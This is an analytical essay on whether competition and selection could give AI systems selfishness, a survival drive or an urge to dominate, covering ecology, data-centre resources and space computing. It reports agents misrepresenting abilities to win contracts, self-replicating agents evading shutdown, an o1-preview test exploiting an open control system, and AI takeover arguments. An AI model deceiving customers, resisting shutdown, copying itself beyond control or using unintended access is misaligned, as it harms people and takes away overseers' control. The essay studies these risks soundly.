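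Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices. Competitors then have to adopt the looser rule or lose business. Hendrycks expects this process to produce agents that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves. Some developers might build altruistic agents, but less altruistic ones would outcompete them. This could happen quickly, since many generations of AI could pass within one human generation.

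Hendrycks expects self-preservation because of Omohundro's instrumental argument, which would apply even without selection. With selection, a self-protective habit could also spread without any agent having worked out why it helps.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. An AI could do that without any concern for itself.

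Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Selfishness tends to evolve under blind selection, where nobody chooses which traits to keep. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet people have bred most of them to be friendly and obedient. A dog that attacks someone often loses its life or its chance to breed. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they think today's AI fits this description.

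They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They also think AI evolves less gradually than animals do, because engineers borrow ideas from rival companies and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Small changes are therefore less likely to build up within one line of descent.

Competition can make a product safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for accidents. This works partly because plane crashes are public. It works less well when buyers can't easily judge what they are getting. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went along. The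 agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

Thousands of years of domestication have not removed the survival instinct that cattle and pigs inherited from their wild ancestors. Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that these animals still struggle when they are in distress. AI has no wild ancestors, which supports Zador and LeCun's view. But the example also suggests that if AI ever evolved a survival drive through blind selection, people might find it hard to breed out.

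### What developers keep and what they remove

The leading AI models are much more like dogs than like Tierra's parasites, because their developers decide what to reward in training, which models to release and when to retire them. Boudry adds that when a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it and selects against that behavior in later versions.

When a company retires a model and replaces it with a retrained successor, many of the old model's traits can survive in the new one. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, because natural selection favors leaving offspring over living longer. Similarly, a model's traits could spread through its successors even if it never resisted being switched off. Resistance would spread only if it led people to copy the model more or base more successors on it.

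Zhang and colleagues found in *SurvAIval* that models differ in how much they protect themselves. There is no good evidence that more self-protective models sell better or leave more successors, and developers have an obvious reason to prefer models that stop when told. Still, self-protection could spread without anyone choosing it if it comes with a trait that people do choose.

Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 agents in a simulated market for arithmetic. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Another copy of the model wrote the new agent's instructions by rewording those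 of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them about the payments or the bankruptcies, so they couldn't plan around either.

| Version, averaged over ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
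| No money; two agents replaced at random each round | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The survivors' instructions came to include lines like "Silence is mandatory". Payments in this market did not depend on accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model gets long sums right more often when it writes out its working. Accuracy seemed to drift upwards in the version with random replacement, so the rewording may account for part of the rise in the first market, but it can't explain the collapse in the second.

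The experiment didn't produce a survival drive, and the agents had no way to protect themselves from bankruptcy. But it suggests how such a drive might arise by accident. Customers may prefer agents that keep going when a job gets difficult, and those agents might also be slower to stop when told to. If so, a market that rewards persistence could make agents harder to shut down, but nobody has shown that the two traits go together.

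Developers could counter this by testing for resistance to shutdown, if the tests work. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, argues that they may not always work, because breeders of AI can judge a complex system only by its behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Selection can even favor traits that a test fails to detect, as it did with the Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during tests. Boudry responds to the wider worry about control by arguing that chess programs have become far stronger over the decades without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are weak evidence about agents that use tools and can act outside a game.

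Control over reproduction also becomes less clear when a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy and modify. Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. He answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, as it was when thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops. This is a fair reply to the claim that such selection is blind. But in the formula above, *d* would then be an average over everyone who copies the model, including people who never check for the trait, so it could easily fall below 9%.

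### Agents that pay for themselves

Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it reproduced and competed without human control. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call it an "ecosystem" scenario in *Evolvable AI*, and contrast it with a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. Several projects have tried to create something like the ecosystem scenario, though people have done more of the work than the projects' publicity suggests.

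One early example is a group of agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger that can also run programs. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes how they earn money by selling digital images of themselves. An agent whose images sell well can afford more offspring, and each differs a little from its parent in appearance and behavior. Buyers therefore select which agents reproduce most, much as pigeon breeders do with their birds.

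In Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in 2024, language-model agents issue their own cryptocurrencies. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can have two "children" once its currency reaches a valuation of $500,000. If the valuation falls too low, the agent "dies" and its remaining funds go to its parent. People wrote the rules, and the owners of an agent's currency vote on its children's traits, although Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". An agent also depends on speculators to keep its valuation up, so being able to excite investors probably helps it more than being able to look after itself.

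A 2024 diagram of Spore.fun's family tree shows three generations. That is far too few to show that selection has changed the agents' character, because a trait with a 10% advantage would spread only from 1% of the population to 1.3% in that time.

Conway Research wrote survival rules into its Automaton, so they did not have to evolve. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes servers that distribute files and buy hosting for copies of themselves. A person starts the first server, and the copies inherit its economic settings. The project has tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market before a full launch on the real ones.

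Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what such a system would need in order to last without people. First it has to break even:

*expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts*

They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. These figures describe different systems and leave out some expenses, but they suggest an agent might already be able to cover its costs for a week. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can do this for long. They note that agents completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in one benchmark, though that result is from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since.

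An agent that earns enough can still disappear if its hosting company shuts it down. To persist, it would have to start new copies faster than people remove the old ones. Models have some of the skills this requires. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and others in which the systems broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve but think such copying could start an evolutionary process that people don't control.

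If agents began to spread this way, attempts to remove them would favor the ones that were hardest to find, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. This is the most likely way for selection to produce a real survival drive in AI, because which agents left copies would depend directly on which ones avoided shutdown. Boudry accepts this danger but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. However, a capable agent might be able to redesign itself, which most viruses can't do.

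Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators first need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve. Spore.fun shows why such a measure is needed, because it has inheritance, mutation and a form of death, but people still make most of the important choices.

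### Scarcity and cooperation

Hendrycks expects competition to make agents selfish over many generations. Scarcity could also change how agents treat each other within a single generation. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tested this by placing 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid with eight food sources. The agents could gather food, trade, train, rest, move or attack each other. Each agent used a fixed amount of food per turn and died if it ran out. Pasichnyk varied this amount and kept the food supply the same.

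| Food used per turn | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks per 100 actions | Agents alive at the end | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 3 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.2 | 11.7 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure. The paper's title refers to a psychological law that people and animals perform best under moderate stress. Trade fell at the harshest settings in large part because the agents died sooner and had fewer chances to trade. Per action, they still traded more than twice as often at 7 units as at 2. Attacks made up roughly one in eight to one in ten actions at every setting, so scarcity did not make these agents noticeably more violent.

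The peak may be due to chance, because Pasichnyk ran only one game at each level except the lowest. A second game at 2 units produced 12 trades, which looks consistent with the first. But three games with an earlier version of the simulation, also at 2 units and with the same number of food sources, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. A single result of 29 is well within that range. Pasichnyk also writes that the agents received no hints about how to behave, but they were told in their instructions they were in a "survival arena", which may have encouraged them to fight.

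In another game, food was easy to get and the agents competed for mates. They made no attacks, which Pasichnyk attributes to the competition for mates. But this was also a single game, with a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions such as sending messages, any of which could explain the lack of attacks.

The agents in Pasichnyk's survival games passed nothing on to later games, so these results can't show what scarcity would do to a population over time. A 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes did include inheritance. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, agents played a game of giving over ten generations, and after each one the higher-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers. Under the same selection rules, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no version without selection, so some of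 the change may have come from how the newcomers wrote their strategies.

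## If AI used different resources from people, would the two still compete?

The agents in Pasichnyk's survival games all depended on the same eight food sources. People and machines share fewer needs, and some writers expect this to prevent conflict between them. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler points out that humans are adapted to "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet", while AI systems would have the whole universe to expand into. He expects them to leave the Earth and "never look back".

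Tipler compares this to early humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. People who wanted to join the AI systems could become "human downloads", copies of their minds running as software. Eventually everyone would have to, because the Sun will engulf the Earth. Tipler also expects AI to be peaceful, since science depends on a free exchange of ideas and AI would have no tribal past.

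The Rift Valley is a poor example because humans spread across the world without giving it up, and millions of people live and farm there today. Software has even less need to leave one place for another, since its owners can send a copy to Mars and keep the original running on Earth. Tipler also suggests that AI systems might take other planets apart, but it is unclear why they would then spare this one.

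### When sharing a resource leads to competition

Ecologists use the term *niche overlap* for how far two species use the same resources. A simple measure, associated with the ecologist Thomas Schoener, adds up the parts of their diets that match:

*overlap = min(p₁, q₁) + min(p₂, q₂) + … + min(pₙ, qₙ)*

Here *pᵢ* is the fraction of the first species' diet that comes from food *i*, and *qᵢ* is the same fraction for the second. If one bird eats 80% insects and 20% seeds, and another eats 20% insects and 80% seeds, their overlap is 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4.

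Sharing a resource leads to competition only when the resource is scarce. Lions and zebras both breathe oxygen, but they don't compete for it because there is plenty. Two desert animals with different diets may still compete for the only waterhole. A species can also harm another without using anything the other needs, as beavers do when they flood a meadow where mice live.

So even if AI could live elsewhere, Tipler's argument works only if the Earth has enough resources for both AI and people, or if resources elsewhere are so much easier for AI to get that it stops using the ones here. AI must also get its resources in a way that leaves the Earth fit for people to live on.

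### What people and data centres both use

AI needs no food or oxygen, but it uses most of the other things that an industrial society runs on.

| Resource | What people use it for | What AI uses it for | Where it runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and oxygen | Staying alive | Nothing | No competition |
| Electricity | Homes, transport and industry | Running and cooling chips | Where grids can't add supply fast enough |
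| Land | Farms, housing and nature | Data centres and power plants | Near cities and grid connections |
| Fresh water | Drinking, washing and crops | Cooling | In dry regions |
| Metals | Buildings, vehicles and wiring | Wiring, transformers and chips | When demand outgrows the mines |
| Chips | Phones, laptops and cars | All of its computing | In memory, at present |

The best evidence that AI and people compete for a resource is for electricity. Data centres could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, according to a projection cited in EconoTimes's *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Turyshev explains in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that new data centres cluster in a few places, so grid connections, transmission lines and equipment tend to run short before annual energy generation does.

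Two groups of economists have estimated how much data centres add to other people's electricity bills. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found that, across a set of American utilities, the data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour and household prices by $1.70 (Nordqvist, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, 2026). The MIT paper reported by EconoTimes puts the increase for households at 2.1%. For a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the first estimate adds $17 a year and the second about $38 at July 2026 prices. Another study found that the burden falls disproportionately on poorer and rural households (CBS News, *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*, 2026).

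People and AI already compete for electricity, though the effect on most households has been small. It could grow, because data centres can afford to pay much more for electricity than they do now. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. If the building cost is spread over five years, doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly total by only 5–8%. An aluminium smelter, which may spend a third of its budget on electricity, would probably close at that price. Data centres spend even less on water, which together with other utilities comes to 1–3% of the building cost, so a town in a dry region can't count on the price of water to keep them away.

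All of this competition is between people, because companies bid for the electricity and their models don't.

### Moving the computers into orbit

Orbital computing is the closest thing we have to a test of Tipler's idea, because a satellite can collect sunlight without a grid connection or a field of solar panels. In 2025, Google's researchers concluded that neither physics nor cost ruled it out. They still had to solve cooling, fast communication with the ground and reliability, according to Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot* (2025). *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes their design, in which 81 satellites fly within a kilometre of a central point.

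On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite with four AI chips on board. It can run them for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*.

The startup Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and says it has since trained a model there. It wants 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing. According to *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026), the company has so far booked 2027 launches for 16 kilowatts. That is slightly more power than one of the latest eight-chip servers needs.

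SpaceX has the largest plan for orbital data centres, a project called Starmind with up to a million satellites. The US Federal Communications Commission conditionally approved it on 25 November 2026. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the first satellite must be working by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040. The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) describes a design with a 70-metre wingspan and 150 kilowatts of computing. A million satellites of that size would use 150 gigawatts, nearly three times the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026) reports that Nvidia has announced a computing platform for the satellites. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) notes that Jeff Bezos's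 company Blue Origin has applied to launch another 51,600.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Launch prices would have to fall a lot for that to happen. Turyshev calculates that an orbital data centre weighs 34–59 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. At about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellites would have to cost a total of $250–$1,000 per kilogram to match the cost of building on the ground. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is roughly $3,400 per kilogram, or 3.4 to 13.5 times as much. At this price, launching a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $136 billion, more than twice van Berkel's highest estimate for building one on the ground.

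Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launches could cost $200 a kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. At $200, the same launch would cost $8 billion. Van Berkel gets only $2 billion by accepting Musk's claim that a satellite can deliver a kilowatt for every 10 kilograms. So the case for orbit depends on a launch price that nobody offers yet and, to a lesser degree, on satellites becoming much lighter. Free sunlight is a limited advantage, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre on the ground.

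Cooling is hard in space even though space is cold. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it, at a rate of

*P = AσT⁴*

where *A* is the area of the radiator, *T* is its temperature in kelvin and *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 kelvin, a bit below the boiling point of water, each square metre sheds about 1,060 watts. A 150-kilowatt satellite would need around 140 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel half that size if both sides radiate. The formula assumes a perfect radiator that absorbs no heat from the Sun or the Earth. Turyshev's fuller calculation gives 2,500 square metres of radiator for a megawatt, along with 5,640 square metres of solar panels.

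Communication between satellites is another limit, especially for training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly while a model learns. On the ground, cables can connect 8,000 racks with at least 4,000 separate paths between one half and the other. If 8,000 satellites form a flat grid and each has laser links only to its four neighbours, van Berkel's formulas give about 89 links between the halves. A cube-shaped formation has 400. Van Berkel concludes that satellites might be competitive for answering users' questions but are unlikely to be a good place to train the largest models.

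Even a successful move to orbit would only partly separate AI's resources from ours. Satellites get their electricity in space, but their chips and metals come from Earth. After about five years, the satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave aluminium oxide behind. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 degrees. Musk has talked about launching a hundred times that much a year. Like the beavers, the satellites could affect the Earth's inhabitants without using anything they need.

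### A gap in the shell

Optimists often say that if a superintelligent AI eventually mined and manufactured everything it needed in space, it would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to be disastrous, disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell. The Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for its sunlight. The gap would be tiny, because the Earth, with radius *R*, blocks only a small disc of the light that spreads out over a sphere of radius *d*, its distance from the Sun:

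*Earth's share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰*

The sunlight that reaches the Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily give you $77, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem implies that an agent indifferent to the Earth would likewise take this sunlight if it could gain anything by doing so.

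This is a good answer to the claim that space is big, and Yudkowsky intends it only as that. It doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent to people or would want so much energy.

The small number is also misleading about an AI's early stage, because it applies to an AI that already controls the rest of the Sun's output. An AI that is just starting out would have its factories, mines and power plants on Earth and would get nearly all its resources there. Competition with people would be worst at that stage, which Tipler's argument doesn't cover.

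### Reasons an AI might leave the gap

An AI might leave people the resources they need even if it cared about them only a little. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cites Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two researchers who think a superintelligence might care slightly about what happens to us. Another commenter points out that Bernard Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. As a share of his fortune, that is more than a million times what the Earth would need as a share of the AI's resources.

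The writer Gwern Branwen answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that a superintelligence would have countless other things to spend its energy on. That is true, but people built the AI and wrote most of what it learned from, and unlike most possible beneficiaries, they already exist. It therefore seems plausible that training could leave an AI with some concern for them. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to instill such concern reliably, and remarks that if we could, we wouldn't need the solar system to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would keep everyone alive.

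An AI's slight concern for people might still be too weak to protect them early on, because sparing them would mean giving up the use of the nearest factories and metals, perhaps for years, as well as some sunlight. Another commenter adds that if the AI dismantled the Earth, breathable air and food would become expensive manufactured goods, and an AI willing to spend only a dollar on your survival wouldn't pay for them.

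An AI with a satiable goal would have a different reason to leave the gap, since it would run out of uses for energy. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI made an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count this as a failure and build another. In his view, it takes only one AI that wants all the sunlight to create a conflict, just as Elon Musk exists even though many people stop working after their first million.

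Yudkowsky cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview as evidence that useful systems try hard. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault had stopped the program from starting. It searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and launched a new copy of the program with a command to print the string. This persistence was alarming, but the task had a clear end, and the model had no further use for computing power once it had the string. Companies certainly profit from AI that solves hard problems. But an AI can work hard on a problem and then stop, so it is less clear that they profit from AI whose goals have no limit.

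The last reason is the risk of a fight. If taking the Earth's sunlight would increase what an AI already has by a fraction of only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, it should hold back if there is more than about a one in two billion chance that it would lose everything in the attempt. But leaving people alone is also risky, because they might build a rival AI. The commenter avturchin suggests that an AI might also spare us to protect its reputation, since other AI systems it met, possibly alien ones, would hesitate to trust an agent that had killed its creators. Someone else objected that a superintelligence would regard humans as a type of rock, so other systems would learn nothing from our destruction about how it treats partners who can negotiate. Whether reputation protects us therefore depends on whether those other systems would see us as partners.

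### Why trade might not pay for our sunlight

Perhaps people could buy the sunlight they need from AIs. The economist David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Each country has a *comparative advantage* in the goods it can make by giving up less of other goods than its trading partner would. Yudkowsky explains this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

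| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both goods faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is larger for buns. So Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hotdogs it wanted, with less work than if it had made them all itself.

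The example assumes that Sylvania's workers will be there whether or not they trade. But they need land to live on and grow food, and Freedonia may have another use for that land. Ricardo showed that the two sides can gain by trading what they make, but his result doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that it will keep its land.

Suppose AI and people compete for land. One person's share of the world's farmland and pasture is about 6,000 square metres. Covered with solar panels, it could produce an average of 60 kilowatts, enough to run about 30 current AI chips. If the income from those chips, after covering their cost, were more than a person could earn, a landlord would make more by renting to an AI company. The person could still have a comparative advantage in something and find customers, but might not earn enough to pay the rent. Something like this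 happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and trucks had made the work of most of them worth less than the cost of their feed.

Unlike horses, people can own land. Someone who owned those 6,000 square metres could rent them out and live on the income, perhaps very comfortably. This works only as long as the AI respects ownership, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would stop doing so once it could gain more by force than by trade.

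In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett objected that showing trade isn't *guaranteed* to protect us doesn't show that it won't. RobertM filled in the missing steps by arguing that an AI might develop technology that makes getting rid of people take fewer resources than trading with them, at a time when no other powerful AI cares enough about people to object. So trade offers some protection while an AI would find it hard to seize what people own, but most of that protection comes from laws and the balance of power, and little from Ricardo's theorem.

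### Waiting for a colder universe

Over a long enough time, AI might avoid competing with us by using its resources later rather than elsewhere. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations are *aestivating*, or sleeping through the hot season. The same argument would apply to an AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible.

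The argument relies on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which falls with temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. If the energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion, the same store of energy will then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. A civilisation willing to wait would gather its materials early and do almost nothing until then.

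Such an AI might still harm people. Sandberg and colleagues expect aestivating civilisations to suppress natural processes that waste the resources they are saving. An AI saving energy for the far future might have a reason to put out the Sun, because a shining star uses up fuel.

Waiting for the universe to cool may bring no benefit. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that Sandberg and colleagues made a mistake about where the heat has to go. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, from the computer's memory into something else. If it has to go into the background radiation, the temperature of that radiation determines how much energy the erasure takes. But the universe is full of things that are not yet as disordered as they could be, such as a hot object near a cold one, and these can absorb the disorder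 instead.

Suppose a computer has two blocks of metal at temperatures *T₁* and *T₂*, each with heat capacity *C*. An ideal engine running on the flow of heat between them can erase bits until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

*N = (C ÷ k ln 2) × ln[(T₁ + T₂)² ÷ 4T₁T₂]*

With two one-kilogram blocks of aluminium at 400 and 200 kelvin, the computer can erase about 10²⁵ bits. The formula doesn't include the temperature of outer space, so that number is the same today as it would be in a trillion years.

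Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting is worthwhile only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to expand. Even cold, inert matter is useful, because a civilisation can build insulated containers from it, trap some of today's background radiation inside and exploit the temperature difference later.

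An agent that always benefits from more computing has a reason to acquire all the matter it can, however remote or otherwise useless, including the Earth. An agent whose work has an end doesn't need unlimited resources. If one star's energy were enough to finish the work, the agent could leave the rest of the universe alone, but it would still compete with us if that star were the Sun.

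## Must an intelligent system be the dominant competitor?

Two AI systems could compete for the same star without either caring about its rank. In popular stories, though, a superintelligent machine usually has to be the "alpha", the dominant competitor that pushes everyone else down, including people. The belief that intelligence leads to this role draws heavily on ideas about animals, and the most famous example, the alpha wolf, turned out to be largely a product of captivity.

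### The alpha wolf

An alpha is the top-ranking animal in a group. The term spread through studies of captive wolves, such as one that Rudolf Schenkel published in 1947. The keepers had put together wolves from different places, and these strangers formed hierarchies with an alpha male and an alpha female at the top. Some researchers later looked for signs of future alphas in litters of captive pups, as though rank were inborn.

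L. David Mech, an American wolf biologist, used the term "alpha" in a classic 1970 book and later campaigned against it. In Mech's view, applying results from captive packs to wild ones is like studying refugee camps to learn about human families. Mech's *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (1999) draws on 13 summers with wild wolves on Ellesmere Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where Mech could watch the animals from as close as a metre and saw no dominance contests. A typical wild pack is a family of two parents and their offspring from the past one to three years. Most of the young leave at one or two, find a mate and start their own pack, so a wolf becomes an "alpha" simply by having pups.

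Wild wolves have ranks. Young wolves lower themselves before their parents, and the breeding female does the same before the breeding male. But rank gave only limited control over food. Mech lists 13 attempts to take food from a packmate, six of which succeeded. A yearling once took food from the breeding male, and the breeding female once kept hers when the male tried to take it.

Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?* describes exceptions in Yellowstone National Park, where elk are plentiful and neighboring packs may attack a young wolf that leaves home. One pack grew to 37 wolves in 2001. A pack that large may have several breeding females, and the biologist David Ausband thinks "alpha" is a fair word for the one in charge.

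Wolves therefore fight over rank in some conditions and hardly at all in others, and differences in intelligence don't explain why. The amount of fighting seems to depend on whether the animals are related and whether they can leave. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because systems that belong to rival companies and depend on the same customers and chips may be more like unrelated wolves in captivity than like a wolf family.

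### Pinker, LeCun and the "apex species"

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover are mistaking a human trait for a feature of intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he writes that they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". For Pinker, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it does not supply the goal. He attributes human despots to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in the brains of one species of primate. Pinker finds it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

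In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry quotes Pinker as saying that we already know of one advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." Boudry adds in a footnote that women still want to stay alive and won't let other people rewrite their goals. So the example shows at most that intelligence can exist without an urge to conquer, not that such an intelligence would let anybody switch it off.

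Yann LeCun made a similar case while he was in charge of AI research at Meta. He expected AI to become more intelligent than people in every field but thought people would remain the "apex species", the one that sets the agenda. The Decoder reports his argument that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, and that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". Political and military leaders often have advisers cleverer than they are, and LeCun saw no reason to feel more threatened by clever machines. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes his prediction that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

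Zador and LeCun had earlier used elephants as an example in Scientific American. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight. If LeCun is right, cleverer animals and people should be no more likely than others to hold high rank, a prediction researchers have tested.

### Do the cleverest come out on top?

Animal studies have produced mixed results on whether dominant animals are more intelligent. *Characterizing innovators* tested black-capped chickadees, small North American songbirds, on two puzzles with food as the prize. Dominant birds were better at the one that required pulling a lever, especially if they came from rural forest. But birds that solved the lever puzzle were no more likely to solve the other, which required ripping paper, so the two tests can't both be good measures of general intelligence.

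Persistence may explain some of the advantage of high-ranking animals in solving problems, because an animal that keeps trying has more chances to find the answer, even if it is no cleverer. In *Persistence and conspecific observations improve problem-solving abilities of coyotes*, dominant coyotes spent 15.8% of each trial working on the problem, while subordinates spent 1.5%. The subordinates were also warier of the unfamiliar apparatus.

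Other studies found no advantage. *Flexibility in Food Extraction Techniques in Urban Free-Ranging Bonnet Macaques, Macaca radiata* reports that in a group of macaques at a temple, adults solved a food puzzle more often than juveniles, and females more often than males, but rank made no detectable difference. *Done deal* reports that a dog's rank did not affect how well it got around a barrier without a demonstration. When their owners showed them the way, though, higher-ranking dogs got faster after one demonstration and lower-ranking dogs after two. In *The tendency for social submission predicts superior cognitive performance*, Matzel, Kolata and colleagues found that male mice inclined to submit, even before they had experienced defeat, did better on cognitive tests.

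In people, intelligence and leadership have a small positive link. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* reviews several meta-analyses and reports correlations of around 0.20 between them. At that level, differences in intelligence account for about 4% of the variation in leadership (0.20 squared). If both traits follow a bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence has about a 56% chance of being above average in leadership, compared with 50% if there were no link.

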